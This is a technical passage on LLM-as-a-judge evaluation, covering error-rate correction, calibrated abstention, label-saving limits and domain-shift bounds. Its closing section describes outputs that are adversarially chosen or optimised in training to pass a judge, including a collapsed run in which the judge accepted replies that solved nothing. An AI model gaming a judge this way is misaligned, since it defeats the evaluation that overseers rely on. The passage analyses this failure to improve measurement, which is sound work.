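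A judge can make different errors on different models' answers, although Lee and colleagues consider stable error rates plausible because testers use the same judge and prompt on both sets of data. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured the effect of such differences by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points. The shared correction applies one set of error rates to both models. The separate method starts with each model's human-labelled score and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all of that model's answers and its pass rate on the labelled ones.

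| Subject and judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Shared correction | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | 14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | 13.7 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a large and apparently significant deficit. Mistral Large's TPR − FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Separate labels restored the right sign but overstated the lead about threefold. In mathematics, the judges' error rates on the two models did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction still made the estimate worse. Failing to detect a difference in error rates is therefore weak evidence that a tester can use the same rates for both models.

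Safety judges' errors also vary with the method used to elicit harmful replies and with the model, so the same mechanism can rank these methods in the wrong order. Testers still often have to assume that error rates stay constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. The paper lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. *Causal Judge Evaluation* instead maps judge scores to expected human scores and uses the result only if it passes a check for changes in the judge's errors.

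### Judging only when confident

A tester who needs reliable individual verdicts, not just a reliable average, can let the judge abstain. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, accept a pairwise verdict only if the judge's confidence is at least some threshold t, chosen so that

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ t) ≥ 1 − α.

The user sets α, the tolerated rate of disagreement. The choice of t depends on a random sample of human labels, which may be unrepresentative, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In the experiments, δ was 0.1.

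To find the threshold, Jung and colleagues start near full confidence and work downwards. At each value, they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the labelled examples above it, then calculate the highest true disagreement rate compatible with that count. They stop before this upper bound exceeds α. Suppose α is 10 per cent and 100 examples lie above a threshold. With five disagreements, the upper bound is about 9 per cent, so the threshold passes. With eight, the upper bound is nearly 13 per cent, so the threshold fails even though the observed rate is below 10 per cent.

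On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85 per cent agreement with people, choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone, with no margin for bad luck, met the target in only 54 per cent of 1,000 random splits of the data. Jung and colleagues' full method, which includes the margin, met it in 91 per cent. It judged 63 per cent of the comparisons and abstained on the rest. Without abstention, GPT-4 agreed with people 78 per cent of the time.

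Like CascadedEval, the full method starts with a cheap judge and passes doubtful cases to stronger ones, but it calibrates a separate threshold for each judge on the cases that earlier judges declined. With three judges, each has at most a δ/3 probability of missing its target, so the probability that any of them misses is at most δ.

To estimate the judge's confidence, Jung and colleagues show it several small sets of example preferences, each from a different annotator where possible, and average the probabilities it then assigns to its verdict. On AlpacaEval, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. The guarantee doesn't depend on this measure being accurate. As long as disagreement generally rises as confidence falls, a poor measure only makes the judge abstain more often.

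However, the labelled examples must come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Suppose that, among accepted cases, the judge agrees with people on 96 per cent of everyday questions and 50 per cent of legal ones. If 90 per cent of the accepted calibration cases are everyday questions and the rest are legal, overall agreement is 91 per cent, above a target of 90. If half the accepted cases in use are legal, agreement falls to 73 per cent, although the judge is no worse at either subject.

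Jung and colleagues studied one such shift by calibrating on answers from some models and testing on answers from others. With the 85 per cent target, the guarantee still held in 91 per cent of runs, while coverage fell to 55 per cent. But the questions still came from Chatbot Arena. A new collection of questions would probably be a harder test, because the judges that Singh and colleagues trained lost more accuracy on unseen questions than on unseen systems.

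Later methods keep the same requirement. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives uncertain cases a second kind of evaluation before abstaining, which raises coverage. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) warns that shift can break its guarantee, and suggests monitoring the thresholds and recalibrating when they drift. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent evidence that such guarantees fail under shift unless testers verify them again.

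Unlabelled text from the new domain cannot replace that verification. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that no procedure using only old labels and new unlabelled data can guarantee accurate confidence without further assumptions. For example, two new domains could have identical texts and judge scores, yet answers scored at 0.8 could be right 90 per cent of the time in one and 40 per cent in the other. A procedure without new labels must give those answers the same corrected score in both domains, so that score will be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them.

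A few labels from the new domain help considerably. Afrin and Shihab tested 13 judges across eight domains and found that a simple adjustment did harm in 9 per cent of cases when fitted to 16 labels from the new domain, compared with 34 per cent when fitted to the old domain. The exact rates are uncertain because each domain had only 40 items.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) point out in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that abstention can also bias a comparison between models when the judge's tendency to abstain is related to a model's performance. For example, if the judge declined mostly hard questions, a model that does well on them would lose its advantage.

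### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how far a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate a model's score without bias. They assume that each output is either good or bad, that the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, and that the labelled outputs are a random sample of those being judged. Let b be the model's true score, the share of its outputs that are good, and let a be the share of outputs on which the judge agrees with the true label. If

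0.5 ≤ a ≤ b,

then even unlimited judge verdicts are worth no more than doubling the number of human labels. A study that would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

The first part of the proof shows that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the labels by more than 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The verdicts explain a share ρ² of the variation in the true labels, and people must still measure the rest.

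The second part shows that ρ² is at most one half. Dorner and colleagues do this by maximising ρ² over the judge's possible error rates, but the argument they use for graded scores gives a shorter route:

1. Without a judge, the variance of the true label is b(1 − b).
2. Suppose that, given the judge's verdict, an output is good with probability r. The remaining variance is r(1 − r), which is at least half the chance that the best guess is wrong.
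3. Guessing "good" every time is wrong with probability 1 − b. Because a is no greater than b, following the judge is wrong at least as often. Guessing "bad" every time, or reversing the judge's verdicts, does no better.
4. The average remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. Dividing by b(1 − b) leaves at least 1/(2b) of the original variance, which is never less than one half.

A judge can fall below this limit when it evaluates newer systems, even if its accuracy stays the same. If a judge correctly classifies 90 per cent of good outputs and 90 per cent of bad ones, its verdicts can multiply the value of the human labels by up to 2.7 for a model that scores 60 per cent, but by at most 1.6 for a newer model that scores 90 per cent. A developer who set the labelling budget using the old model would collect too few labels for the new one.

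For yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the best possible factor was below two, and often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Lee and colleagues found similarly modest results on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for their correction to beat using the same human labels directly. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

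The limit rises if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could in principle make each label as useful as up to eight labels without the judge. A specialised evaluator might be this accurate, as might a judge on a task with easily checked answers.

Using a weak judge without any human labels can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and testers use its answers as the key. Model A gets those 70 right and 10 more, and model B gets the 70 right and 20 more. The key is wrong on the other 30 questions, so a model earns a point on them only when it answers incorrectly. A therefore scores 90 and B scores 80, when their true scores are 80 and 90.

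### A bound on error in a new domain

None of these results predicts how an evaluator will do in a new domain before anyone has labelled data from it. The classical attempt is a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier with two possible outputs, it is

new error ≤ old error + D/2 + λ.

D measures how different the inputs in the two domains are for the class of evaluators. If two evaluators in this class disagree on 5 per cent of news texts and 25 per cent of medical ones, then D/2 is at least 0.20. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single evaluator in the class can achieve. With an old error of 0.10, a D/2 of 0.20 and a λ of 0.08, the new error is at most 0.38.

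The proof compares the evaluator with the one that achieves λ. In the old domain, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Moving to the new domain raises their disagreement by at most D/2. In the new domain, the evaluator's error is at most this disagreement plus the other evaluator's error.

For text, both added terms are hard to estimate. Estimating λ requires labels from the new domain, and a tester who has those labels can measure the evaluator's error directly. Without them, the tester can't rule out a large λ, even if the texts in both domains are identical. For example, if people adopt a different definition of harm for the same replies, D is zero, but λ can be large because no single evaluator can satisfy both definitions.

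D can be estimated without labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximate this kind of distance by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the distance. But a large language model could easily separate medical abstracts from news by their vocabulary, whether or not that difference affects judgements of quality. D/2 would then be close to 1, and the bound would be useless because it would allow an error rate close to 100 per cent.

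Estimating D from samples also adds an allowance for chance,

4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of unlabelled texts from each domain, v measures how flexible the class of evaluators is, and δ is again the probability that the result fails. With a v of 1,000 and a million texts from each domain, the allowance is already 0.68, and large neural networks are far more flexible than that.

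A simpler description of the text, such as word counts, makes the domains easier to compare but may leave out what matters. Afrin and Shihab tried to correct for shift by giving more weight to old examples whose words resembled those of the new domain. This correction is exact if the weights are right, the old data cover every kind of text in the new domain, and the same text would get the same label in both domains. Their method worked on artificial shifts that met these conditions but not on real changes of domain, and they trace the failure to how they represented the text.

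The bound helps explain why a metric such as COMET can do well on news and badly on biomedical abstracts, and why adding biomedical ratings to its training helped. The explanation is only by analogy, because COMET predicts graded scores, which the bound doesn't cover. The bound is also an upper limit, so a large D allows a large loss of accuracy but doesn't predict one. COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical texts.

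### Outputs chosen because they pass

The correction and the confidence guarantee both depend on the judged outputs being a fair sample of the kind people labelled. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing outputs the judge gets wrong. If 95 per cent of a judge's accepted verdicts are right, an attacker who can find the outputs behind the other 5 per cent can submit only those. Afrin and Shihab therefore treat adversarial pressure as a separate question from the shifts they study.

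Training against a judge has the same effect without an attacker. In the collapsed training run Zhao and colleagues described, the judge accepted about 90 per cent of replies that solved nothing. If a tester had earlier measured a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 on ordinary answers, the correction would raise the 90 per cent to 94 per cent, although the true rate of correct replies was about zero.

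Generating many outputs and keeping one that passes gives the judge many chances to err, so a false positive rate measured on single attempts is the wrong one to use. A tester can fix this by having people label the outputs that remain after selection. But if the developer then trains the system further against the same judge, the system's outputs change again and the tester needs new labels.
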